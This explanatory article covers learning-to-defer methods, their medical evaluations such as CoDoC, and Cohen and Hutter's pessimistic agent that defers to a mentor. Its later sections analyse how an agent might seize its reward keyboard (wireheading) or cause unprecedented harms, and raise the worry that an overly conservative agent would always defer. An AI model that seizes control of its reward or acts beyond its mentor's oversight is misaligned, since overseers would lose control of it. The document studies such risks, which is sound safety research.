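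Mozannar and Sontag tested the loss on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts who were perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. They compared it with a simpler method, which trains a classifier and a separate model that predicts whether the expert will be right, then defers if the second model is more confident than the first. With 2,000 training images and an expert who knew five classes, the extra-class network and its expert reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for the simpler method. A system trained with an older loss, which averages the errors of program and expert according to the probability of deferring, never learned to defer, because the classifier's training loss fell towards zero while the expert's errors stayed constant.

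### Two kinds of consistency

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. The extra-class loss has this property, as the calculation with shares suggests. But real programs search only a limited class of functions, and Bayes-consistency guarantees little in that case.

Suppose a program can use only one cut-off for heart width, but adults need 0.50 and infants need 0.60. The radiologist reads infants' films perfectly but is less reliable on adults' films. The best plan is to set the cut-off at 0.50 and defer every infant's film to the radiologist. If the program instead chooses the best single cut-off for all patients before deciding which films to defer, that cut-off may be nearer 0.60, and the program will then misread many adults' films even if it defers every infant's.

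A surrogate loss is realizable-consistent if minimising it over a class of classifiers and deferral rules finds a pair with zero system loss whenever the class contains one.

The extra-class loss isn't realizable-consistent, because it penalises the network for failing to learn cases that the expert will handle. If the radiologist reads an infant's film correctly and the network puts 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on the correct label, the network is right to defer, but its loss is 4.63, compared with 1.39 if it put half on each. Training therefore keeps pushing a network with little capacity to fit the infants' films, which makes it less accurate on the adults'. In 200 random problems with linear rules, Mozannar and Sontag found that their standard loss only matched the simpler method. A modified version, which left the correct label out of the loss wherever the expert was right, was 6.4 percentage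 points more accurate on average.

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, propose a loss that removes the conflict:

−2 log( *s*(*y*) + 1{*m* = *y*} · *s*(defer) ).

When the expert is right, the network can split its probability between the correct label and "defer" in any proportion. The infant's film now has a loss of 0.02. On artificial data with a perfect linear solution, this loss brought the error close to zero, while none of the earlier methods tested did. In a noisier problem with 1,000 examples, where the best possible error was 7.5%, the new loss gave an error of 17.8%, compared with 21.4% for the best earlier method.

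Mozannar and colleagues proved that their loss was realizable-consistent but could not determine whether it was also Bayes-consistent. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) showed that it is in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. In their analysis, the correct label is always an acceptable output, and "defer" is also acceptable when the expert is right. Their losses apply a decreasing function Ψ to the total share on acceptable outputs. Choosing Ψ(*t*) = −log *t* gives the 2023 loss, apart from the factor of 2.

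Both properties are easy to see when Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t*, because the loss becomes 1 − *s*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · *s*(defer). Averaged over the oddly shaped chests, it is 1 minus 0.8 times the share of the likelier label, minus 0.2 times the share of the other label, minus 0.9 times the share of "defer". This is lowest when the entire share goes to "defer", the option most likely to be right. If a perfect pair exists, the loss can approach zero only when nearly every decision is acceptable. This version also remains consistent when the cost of deferring includes a fee, a case the proof for the logarithm does not cover.

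On real data, the choice of loss has mattered less for accuracy. Mao and colleagues compared six losses on images, tweets and criminal-justice records. On each dataset, the best and worst average accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, which was often within the variation between runs. The models differed more in how often they deferred. On the images, models trained with the original extra-class loss deferred 36% of the time, while those trained with two of the new losses deferred 23% of the time and were slightly more accurate.

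### Why the best pair is hard to find

Minimizing a realizable-consistent loss gives an error-free classifier and deferral rule when such a pair exists, but training may not reach the minimum. Suppose a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule exist that together make no errors. Mozannar and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a linear pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. Without deferral, a perfect linear classifier can be found in polynomial time if one exists.

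The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". An input is positive only if it passes two linear tests, A and B. A perfect pair of classifier and deferral rule exists, because the system can defer every input that fails test B and apply test A to the rest. An algorithm that found a good pair would therefore also learn to recognise inputs that pass both tests, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

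An exact method still works for problems of moderate size. For each training example *i*, let *t_i* be 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let *r_i* be 1 if the system defers and 0 otherwise. The classifier's contribution to the loss is (1 − *r_i*) · *t_i*, a product of two unknowns, which solvers handle badly. But since both are 0 or 1, the product equals max(0, *t_i* − *r_i*), which linear inequalities can express. Training then becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem that good commercial software can handle. With *n* examples, the program has 2*n* yes-or-no variables.

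In the noisy problem with 1,000 examples, the exact method had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new surrogate. It also lets the user add conditions, such as a limit on the share of cases deferred. The hardness result explains why the realizable-consistent surrogate is not convex, which means training can get stuck in a local minimum. Even so, Mozannar and colleagues found that ordinary training reached zero error on the training data in their linear experiments where a perfect solution existed.

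### Several experts, fixed programs and extra information

With several experts, the system should pick the option with the lowest expected loss, which is the chance of error plus any fee. Suppose a program is 80% likely to be right about a film. A larger AI model is 88% likely to be right, for a fee worth 0.02 errors, and a radiologist is 95% likely to be right, for a fee worth 0.10. The expected losses are 0.20, 0.14 and 0.15, so the system should send the film to the larger model.

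*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) extends the extra-class loss by adding one class for each expert. The term for expert *j* has weight 1 − *c_j*, where *c_j* is the cost of using that expert on the example, so inexpensive and accurate experts get more weight. The extended loss is Bayes-consistent but, like the single-expert loss, not realizable-consistent.

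Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) obtain both properties in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, but the logarithm no longer works. Their general formula subtracts a term to avoid counting the correct label more than once. With the logarithm, if two experts are both right about an example, the loss can fall towards minus infinity as the share of the correct label goes to zero, so one such example can outweigh all the others. With Ψ(*t*) = 1 − *t*, the loss in this case is 1 minus the total share on the correct label and the two experts, so it can't fall below zero.

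Often the program already exists and nobody may change it, as with a commercial diagnostic tool. In two-stage training, the fixed program counts as one of the experts, and the system learns only which expert should take each case. The 2025 paper gives loss functions with both kinds of consistency for two experts, and for more than two under further assumptions.

In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let the system choose both the expert and what extra information the expert receives. For example, one radiologist might misread 10% of a certain kind of film, while another misreads 15%, or only 4% when given the patient's earlier films. If retrieving those films carries a penalty equal to 0.03 errors, the second radiologist's expected loss with them is 0.07, below the first radiologist's 0.10, so that pairing is the best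 choice. The system has to decide before it sees the extra information, so it compares the expected loss for every pairing of expert and information source, including no source.

A natural design has one part that chooses the expert and another that chooses the information, and it multiplies their losses. Montreuil and colleagues show that this can select the wrong expert. Suppose expert A has a penalty of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and expert B has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The system should choose A without advice. But with exponential losses, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of its two penalties, which gives 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. The system picks B because A's score includes the high penalty for advice that A would never have used.

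Scoring every pairing as a separate class avoids this error but can waste data. Extra information is costly, so most training records include only some of the sources. Montreuil and colleagues therefore use one expert working without advice as a reference, whose result is known for every record. The system learns how often the reference errs, and how often each pairing errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong. If the reference errs 20% of the time, and a pairing errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, the pairing's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Records without the paid information still improve the estimate for the reference. On two datasets, one for fact-checking, this method with complete records had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, although the results are from development data.

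### Results with clinicians' decisions

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. CoDoC leaves the diagnostic program unchanged and uses only its confidence score. It estimates from past cases with known outcomes how often the program and the clinicians were right at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better. A setting determines how much a missed disease counts relative to a false alarm.

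Diseases are rare in screening, so these estimates are based on little data. The researchers fitted the rule for British mammograms to 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. Many different thresholds fitted such data equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores, which gives a single answer.

The researchers then tested it on mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who are correctly cleared.

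| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with one reader, set for fewer false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |

When set for fewer false alarms, CoDoC with double reading would have found about three more cancers than double reading alone and recalled about 200 fewer healthy women. The paper reports that deferring to double reading saved 1.4 human readings per woman, and that the total reduction in clinical workload was 66%. Its summary also claims 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

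Dvijotham and colleagues also write that CoDoC with one reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of a single reader's workload. This claim is weaker because sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, although specificity was slightly higher. At that sensitivity, CoDoC with one reader would miss about 13 more of the 414 cancers than double reading.

For tuberculosis, CoDoC was tested with five commercial programs that read chest X-rays. It reduced false positives by 5–15% for three of them without losing sensitivity. For the other two, the study showed that no rule based on the confidence score could have brought a significant improvement. A confidence score helps only if it separates the X-rays the program reads better from those the clinicians read better.

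Other studies also find that programs and doctors can complement each other. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis and the program at early scarring of the liver. A rule for choosing between them reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7–92.0%. In *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, a program diagnosed pneumonia confidently in over half the test cases and passed the rest to a group of radiologists who answered jointly. The combination was more accurate than either alone.

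Some hospitals may prefer to keep a human reader for every case. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* pairs a program with a human reader for retinal photographs, with arbitration as in double reading. This substantially reduced the human workload compared with two human readers, and diagnostic performance was comparable in some settings. A human reads every photograph regardless of the program's confidence, so the system doesn't need to learn a deferral rule.

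### How people handle deferred cases

In the mammography study, CoDoC "deferred" to readings made years earlier by clinicians who did not know that any program was involved. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting hypothetical when it announced the work. The calculation assumes that a clinician reads a deferred film exactly as before.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The task was to say whether a photograph contained an animal. In the original data, the program was right 97.2% of the time and individual volunteers 96.1%, while a perfect choice between them would have reached 99.4%. Each participant in the experiment judged 80 photographs that the program had deferred, 20 with each of four messages:

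- no information about the program
- a note that the program had deferred
- the program's prediction
- both the note and the prediction

People were significantly more accurate when they learned that the program had deferred but did not see its prediction. Showing the prediction could make them less accurate. The researchers had balanced the photographs so that the program was wrong on half of them, which made its prediction no better than chance. Any good deferral rule has a similar effect, because it gives people the cases where the program's prediction is least useful.

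Clinicians can also misinterpret the absence of a prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which a program showed clinicians its predictions for some conditions and withheld them for others. Withholding unreliable predictions partly reduced the harm from wrong advice. But clinicians missed more conditions and undertreated patients more often than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had passed a check showing they understood that it was not itself a prediction. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show the effect.

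Such changes can reverse the best decision. If a radiologist normally reads a kind of film correctly 90% of the time but only 75% of the time after a deferral, a program that is right 80% of the time should read those films itself rather than defer them. A hospital would therefore need to measure *q* on cases the program has deferred, showing clinicians the same message they will see in practice.

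### When the other assumptions fail

Training requires examples with both the expert's answer and a correct label obtained separately. If a radiologist's reading is also used as the label, the radiologist appears never to be wrong. The examples must also include enough of the expert's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag bound how much worse the classifier and deferral rule with the fewest training errors can be than the best pair in the class. One term in their bound shrinks only as if there were half as many examples as expert mistakes. If a radiologist misreads 5% of 10,000 films, that is equivalent to 250 examples.

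When expert labels are scarce, a second model can predict the missing ones. Mozannar and Sontag had human labels for only 5,000 images, so they trained a model to predict whether a typical person would be wrong about each of another 50,000. Their system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.2% for the simulated person alone and 95.1% for the simpler method of comparing confidences. But it needed more human help, deferring on 48% of images instead of about 21%. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) cites several later methods for cases where expert labels are few or missing.

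An expert's skill may change with fatigue, practice or staff turnover, but a rule trained once will keep using the old estimate of *q*. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses this problem. One response is to keep learning during use. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this approach with three groups of human labellers. The researchers added noise so that each group was reliable on only four of ten kinds of image. The algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable groups, and the experts it chose were substantially more accurate than those chosen at random.

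Experts also have limited time. If a radiologist can read only one more film, the program should defer the one where the radiologist would most improve the chance of a correct reading, which may not be the one the program is least confident about. Suppose the program is 55% likely to be right about one film and the radiologist 60%, while for a second film the figures are 80% and 95%. Deferring the second film prevents three times as many errors on average. A fixed limit on the share of deferrals, as in the exact method of Mozannar and colleagues, leads to ranking cases by this improvement. Such a limit does not account for queues that grow and shrink during the day, which is why *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies deferral to congested experts.

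If no expert is available, joint training can leave the hospital worse off than ordinary training, because a program that has learned to complement a radiologist may be very inaccurate on the films it usually defers. Mozannar and colleagues reduce this risk by adding the ordinary classification loss, so that the program learns something about every film, but the combined loss is no longer realizable-consistent.

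A system with a low loss can also treat groups unequally. Mozannar and Sontag trained a program to detect hate speech and offensive language and paired it with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The difference in false-positive rates between the two groups of tweets was 0.226 for the program and 0.03 for the moderator, but 0.449 for a system that deferred to whichever was more confident. Training with their own loss function did not significantly reduce the difference. With the exact method, a user can require equal error rates across groups if the training data identify the groups.

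The deferral rule is a learned predictor, so it can fail on inputs unlike its training data. If all the training films show adults, they provide no evidence of how well the model or the radiologist reads infants' films. CoDoC uses only the model's score, so it treats a confident misreading of an infant's film like a confident reading of an adult's. A hospital could send unfamiliar films to a radiologist before applying the deferral rule, but it would be assuming that the radiologist reads them better than the model, without having measured it.

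## A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

A program that defers some X-rays to a radiologist can learn from past films that come with both the radiologist's reading and the right answer. An agent that acts over time may have no such record for the actions that matter most, because nobody has tried them. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed for this situation. The agent plans for the worst outcome it finds plausible, and lets a mentor choose the action when the mentor might do much better than that.

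### World-models and their weights

The agent is a reinforcement learner, meaning it learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent or its mentor chooses an action, and the agent then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A world-model is a rule that gives the probability of every possible observation and reward, based on the latest action and everything that happened before it, so it can describe a machine that works a thousand times and then breaks. Cohen and Hutter do not assume that situations repeat, that the agent can undo its actions or that anyone will reset it.

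The agent starts with a list of world-models, which may be infinite, and gives each a positive prior weight, with the weights summing to 1. After each step, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, which gives the posterior. For example, if there were only two models, with equal weights, and they assigned the latest observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their weights would become 2/3 and 1/3. A Bayesian learner can cope with chance events because it only lowers a hypothesis's weight after a wrong prediction, whereas the enumeration algorithm from KWIK learning deletes a hypothesis after one wrong prediction.

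A policy's value in a world-model is its expected total reward there, with later rewards counting less. A reward *k* steps ahead counts γ^*k* times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. Cohen and Hutter multiply the total by 1 − γ to keep values between 0 and 1, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

The designer sets the agent's pessimism with a number β between 0 and 1. The agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their total weight exceeds β. It then works out the lowest value that each policy has in any of these models, and chooses the policy for which this lowest value is highest. In symbols, it chooses the policy π that maximises

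min over ν in 𝓜^β of V(π, ν),

where 𝓜^β is the set of top models and V(π, ν) is the value of π in model ν. The result is the agent's pessimistic value.

Suppose an agent runs a water-treatment plant. The usual treatment earns a reward of 0.6 at every step. A cheaper treatment exists, but nobody has tried it at this plant, and the agent has three world-models that differ about its effects:

| World-model | Posterior weight | Reward per step, usual treatment | Reward per step, new treatment |
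| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The new treatment works | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| It damages the filters | 0.07 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| It poisons the water | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian agent averages over the models, expects 0.824 from the new treatment, and switches to it. With β = 0.8, the pessimistic agent also switches, because the first model alone has enough weight. With β = 0.95, it must also consider the second model, which lowers the worst case for the new treatment to 0.2, so the agent keeps the usual treatment. With β = 0.98, it considers all three models.

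This is the reverse of R-max, which assumes that an unfamiliar action leads to the highest possible reward. Cohen and Hutter adapted their design from Peter Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which plans for the best case in a set of models so that it will explore.

Methods that plan for the worst case existed before Cohen and Hutter's. Some considered every possible outcome, however unlikely, but Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Others considered only small errors in a model that was already roughly right about every state, but to learn such a model, an agent would first have to visit the disastrous states it is supposed to avoid.

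### When the agent asks

An agent this cautious would never try the new treatment and so would never find out whether it works. The mentor does the exploring instead. The agent keeps a second list, of mentor-models, each of which is a policy that the mentor might be following. It updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. At each step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
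2. It calculates *X*, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It draws a positive random number *Z*, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2.
4. If *X* is greater than *Y* + *Z*, where *Y* is its pessimistic value, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if *Y* is 0. Otherwise, the agent follows its own policy.

Drawing from the posterior in this way is known as Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

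At the water plant with β = 0.95, *Y* is 0.6. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the mentor's policy is to use the new treatment. *X* exceeds 0.6 only if the agent draws both that mentor-model and the first world-model, which happens with probability 0.45. *X* is then 0.9, and the agent defers if *Z* is below 0.3, which has probability 0.15. The agent therefore defers on about 7% of steps. If the mentor does use the new treatment and earns 0.9, the two more pessimistic world-models lose their weight and the agent starts to use the treatment itself.

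The random number is always above zero but can be as small as one likes. The agent therefore has some chance of asking whenever the mentor might have an advantage, and that chance falls to zero as the possible advantage does.

Cohen and Hutter call the case *Y* = 0 the zero condition. It means that, for every policy, at least one of the top models predicts no reward ever again, so the agent has no option it can accept. To keep this from lasting forever, the real rewards must always stay above some small positive number, although the agent can still treat a reward of zero as possible. In a less formal forum post with the same title as the paper, *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that operators who broke this rule would invalidate the performance results but not the safety results (michaelcohen, 2020).

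### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove two results about performance, assuming that the true world is one of the agent's world-models and that the mentor's real policy is one of its mentor-models. With probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well in the true world as the mentor's, up to an arbitrarily small shortfall in value, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

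The proof starts from the fact that a model with substantial weight must eventually predict the results of the agent's actual actions correctly, because it would otherwise keep losing weight. It may still be wrong about actions that nobody takes. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed margin. The agent would keep deferring with at least some fixed probability, so in the long run it would sometimes see the mentor act for *k* steps in a row, for any number *k*. Its top models would therefore become accurate about the mentor's next *k* steps.

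If the mentor's advantage came from the next *k* steps, copying the mentor for *k* steps would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own policy, and the agent would have done that. The advantage must therefore come from more than *k* steps ahead. This holds for every *k*, and distant rewards add almost nothing to the value, so the mentor cannot keep a fixed margin over the agent. If γ is 0.9, for example, everything beyond the next 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the value.

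In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah summarises the second result as the agent querying the mentor "finitely many times". The theorem is weaker, and guarantees only that the probability of a query goes to zero. An agent that deferred with probability 1/*t* at step *t* would meet that condition, but its expected number of queries would be about 14 after a million steps and would keep growing without limit.

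### Why the agent respects precedent

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. Formally, an event *E* is a set of histories that each end in an action, and *E* happens when the agent's history, including the current action, is in the set. Releasing untreated water is such an event if one could tell from the record of actions, observations and rewards that it was happening.

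Let μ be the true world and *w*(μ) its prior weight. The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the agent never takes an action that makes *E* happen for the first time:

1 − (1 − β)/(*c_E* *w*(μ)),

where *c_E* is a positive constant that depends on *E*. If *E* ever happens, then with at least this probability the mentor chose the action that caused it first. The designers don't have to describe *E* to the agent or even think of it.

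The proof uses an imaginary world, μ_*E*, which is exactly like the true one until *E* happens. From then on, the reward is zero.

1. The agent's list contains μ_*E*. To ensure this, Cohen and Hutter assume that the list contains every world-model that stays within certain limits on computing time and memory, and that a program can check for *E* cheaply enough to keep μ_*E* within them.
2. As long as *E* has not happened, μ and μ_*E* make identical predictions, so no observation can favour one over the other. If μ_*E* started with *c_E* times the weight of μ, it still has *c_E* times the weight of μ.
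3. The models outside the top set have a total weight below 1 − β. Whenever μ_*E* has more weight than that, it must be in the set.
4. While μ_*E* is in the set, any policy whose next action causes *E* has a worst case of 0. If another policy has a positive worst case, the agent prefers that one. If no policy does, the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses. Either way, the agent does not cause *E*.
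5. The agent can therefore cause *E* only if the weight of μ_*E* has fallen to 1 − β or less, which means that the weight of the true world has fallen to (1 − β)/*c_E* or less.

The last part of the proof shows that the true world μ rarely loses so much weight. In the true world, 1 divided by the posterior weight of μ behaves like a fair bet, because its expected value after the next step always equals its current value. If it had more than a 1 in *c* chance of ever growing by a factor of *c*, a gambler could make money on average by buying it now and selling it when it had grown that much, which is impossible with a fair bet. The weight of μ therefore has at most a 1 in *c* chance of ever falling to *w*(μ)/*c*. Setting *w*(μ)/*c* equal to (1 − β)/*c_E* gives the bound in the theorem.

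One consequence is that, as β approaches 1, the agent almost certainly never takes an action that the mentor had zero probability of taking in the same situation, provided that a program can identify such actions with little enough computation. This doesn't help much if the mentor has a tiny chance of doing almost anything, because few actions then have a probability of exactly zero.

### How much pessimism is enough

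The product *c_E* *w*(μ) is the prior weight of μ_*E*. The guarantee therefore depends on how much prior weight the agent gives to a world in which *E* would end all reward.

Suppose *c_E* is 0.001 and *w*(μ) is 0.01, so μ_*E* has a prior weight of 0.00001. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁷, so β must be at least 0.9999999. With β = 0.999, which sounds very cautious, the formula gives −99, so it guarantees nothing.

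Cohen and Hutter reply that *w*(μ) can start much larger if the mentor chooses every action for a while at the start and the resulting posterior becomes the new prior. If this raises *w*(μ) from 0.01 to 0.5, 1 − β can be 50 times larger. But this initial period does not change *c_E*, since μ and μ_*E* assign the same probabilities to everything that happens while the mentor avoids *E*.

michaelcohen points out that complicated events require more pessimism. If each extra bit in a world-model's program halves its prior weight, an event that takes 30 bits to describe has a *c_E* of about 10⁻⁹.

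| *c_E* | *w*(μ) | Largest 1 − β for a 1% failure bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 10⁻¹³ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

A single β can at least protect against many events at once. The agent can cause an event with a *c_E* of 0.001 or more only after the weight of the true world has fallen to (1 − β)/0.001 or less. Every such event requires the weight to fall at least this far, so however many there are, the chance that the agent causes any of them is still at most 1% in the first row.

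The theorem is harder to apply to slow disasters. It concerns an event that happens as soon as the agent acts, but a chemical might take ten years to contaminate a reservoir. The forum post's solution is to count taking an action that will probably cause *E* later as an event in its own right, which happens immediately. However, predicting contamination may take far more computation than detecting it. The new event may then exceed the limit on world-models, and the theorem would not apply to it.

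### The coin-flip mentor

A very pessimistic agent does not necessarily end up as a copy of its mentor, as an example from Cohen and Hutter shows. At each step there are two actions, heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor picks by flipping a fair coin, so it earns 0.75 on average.

The agent's share of heads provably stays above 1/2 in the long run, with probability 1, whatever β is. The agent must eventually do at least about as well as the mentor from every point on, so its value cannot stay noticeably below 0.75. Suppose it plays tails and, counting from that tails, never lets the number of heads exceed the number of tails. Its best option is then to alternate, starting with tails. With γ = 0.9, the value of this is only 0.737, because the better reward always comes second. So after each tails, heads must get ahead within a limited number of steps.

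The example also shows a gap in the safety theorem. Suppose an observer watches the actions to find out whether the coin is fair. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become 99% certain that the coin favoured heads. With the pessimistic agent, the observer reaches that level of certainty with probability 1. Reaching it for the first time is an unprecedented event that can be detected by counting, so if β is close enough to 1, the agent probably won't cause it. Both results can hold only if the mentor usually makes the final flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to that certainty.

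An agent could similarly bring a plant so close to an accident that an ordinary action by the mentor sets it off. The theorem also covers the event of bringing the plant to that point if a program can recognise it with little enough computation, but designers can't assume that a program can.

### Pessimism about where reward comes from

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument that pessimism could stop an agent from seizing control of its own reward, known as wireheading. Suppose operators in Oxford type the agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts high reward when the operators are satisfied, and another predicts high reward whenever anyone presses the right keys. Both models fit the past equally well if only satisfied operators have ever pressed those keys.

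An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from testing which model was right, and the obvious test is to take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models in its top set would expect little reward from this, because in the first model the operators would be unhappy about it. It would do better to satisfy the operators, which earns reward in both models. The forum post suggests that this would need a much lower β than the theorem does, since both models would have substantial weight. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and do not claim to have settled the matter.

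### The assumptions about the world-models

All the results assume that the agent's list of world-models includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the list contains every world-model that a computer could simulate in principle. An agent that anyone could run would need a much shorter list, and it would then face the objection from MIRI's talk that the real world is too large to be one of the learner's hypotheses.

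Part of the safety argument would still hold if the true model were missing from the list. A wrong model ν on the list also has a version ν_*E* in which *E* ends all reward, and the weights of the two stay in a fixed ratio until *E* happens. But the bound on how much weight a model can lose holds only for the true model. Without it, weight may keep moving between wrong models, and it could settle on one whose pessimistic version has too little weight to enter the top set. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which an agent also plans for the worst case over a set of possibilities, as an approach to problems in which the true world fits none of the learner's hypotheses.

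No one can run the agent in its general form. The paper includes an algorithm that approximates the agent's policy to within a chosen error, but the algorithm goes through every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. For a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward at each step, the algorithm would have to check 10⁴⁵⁹ sequences for each model.

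The post suggests approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. It also notes that any approximation might lose the safety guarantee. Cohen's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, extends the approach to an agent that only imitates its mentor, and develops faster ways to estimate uncertainty. Gaussian process modelling, a standard method, takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points, while Cohen's version takes time proportional to the number itself, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 100,000 points, ignoring constants, that is under two million operations instead of 10¹⁵. This speeds up one part of a pessimistic agent, but choosing a plan over a long horizon is a separate problem.

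### Whether a safe agent would be useful

The safety bound holds from the first step, but the performance results apply only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter know of no finite performance bounds for agents in environments this general, and they explain that traps rule out the usual regret bounds. An operator therefore cannot calculate how long the agent will take to match the mentor or how often it will ask before then. According to the post, a more pessimistic agent will probably need more observations before it starts acting by itself.

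The paper also concedes that an agent with a safe β might never become much better than a human. Shah's comment attributes a stronger worry to Cohen, that such an agent would always defer. The theorem rules this out for any β below 1, but the agent could still defer nearly always for longer than anyone would wait.

Cohen and Hutter are more hopeful. They suggest that an agent with β = 0.99 would outperform people wherever people fail to exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given the evidence they have seen. Cohen and Hutter guess that this happens very often. They may be right, but the theorem requires a probability far above 99%. In the worked case above, the comparable patterns would have to be 99.99999% likely to be real, and people probably overlook fewer of those.

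The theorem also applies to harmless events that have never happened before. Just as the agent can imagine a world in which reward ends after the first release of poisoned water, it can imagine one in which reward ends after the first successful repair of a leaking pipe. If the two events are equally simple to describe, the two worlds may have similar prior weights, and a β that prevents one event will tend to prevent the other. The agent can learn that the repair is harmless if the mentor carries it out, but it contributes few new ideas. Shah compares pessimism in this respect to methods that penalise an AI for having a large impact. He doubts that either approach, without information about human values, can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

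*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, another forum post, objects that designers have no principled way to choose β. The best value may differ between situations, and designers can't tell in advance where performance collapses. In the post's example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, and pressing it might start a launch or cancel one. Always avoiding new actions would not guarantee safety, because leaving the button alone could be fatal.

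If β is high enough, the zero condition makes the agent ask its mentor when no action is safe, including doing nothing. For example, if the top set contains one model in which pressing the button ends all reward and another in which not pressing it does, every policy has a worst case of 0, so the agent asks. With a lower β, the set may contain only one of these models, and the agent will then act on it without asking.

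The same rule addresses a concern raised in the forum discussion *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* that a conservative AI might freeze when every option looks bad. The discussion describes a human assistant who stops and asks when torn between options. The pessimistic agent does this too, but asking prevents a freeze only if somebody answers in time.

### Familiar harms and unsafe mentors

The theorem does not protect against harms that have already happened. If the plant's operators once released untreated water and the agent went on receiving rewards, the world-model in which such a release ends all reward has lost its weight. The agent may then release untreated water again if doing so increases its reward. It may also do so much more often than the operators did, just as it plays heads more often than the coin-flipping mentor. A release larger than any before, or a tenth release in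 one month, would still be a new event, but each has its own *c_E*, which may be too small for the chosen β.

The theorem also does not limit what the mentor does. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the system is safe only if the mentor knows what is safe. Cohen agreed that a mentor who killed everyone would make the combined system deadly, but replied that the mentor only has to act safely and doesn't need to know what is safe. A plant operator who follows the usual procedures may never cause a certain chemical reaction, even without knowing that it exists. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over systems in which a human watches the agent and intervenes, because the human might not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never have taken themselves.

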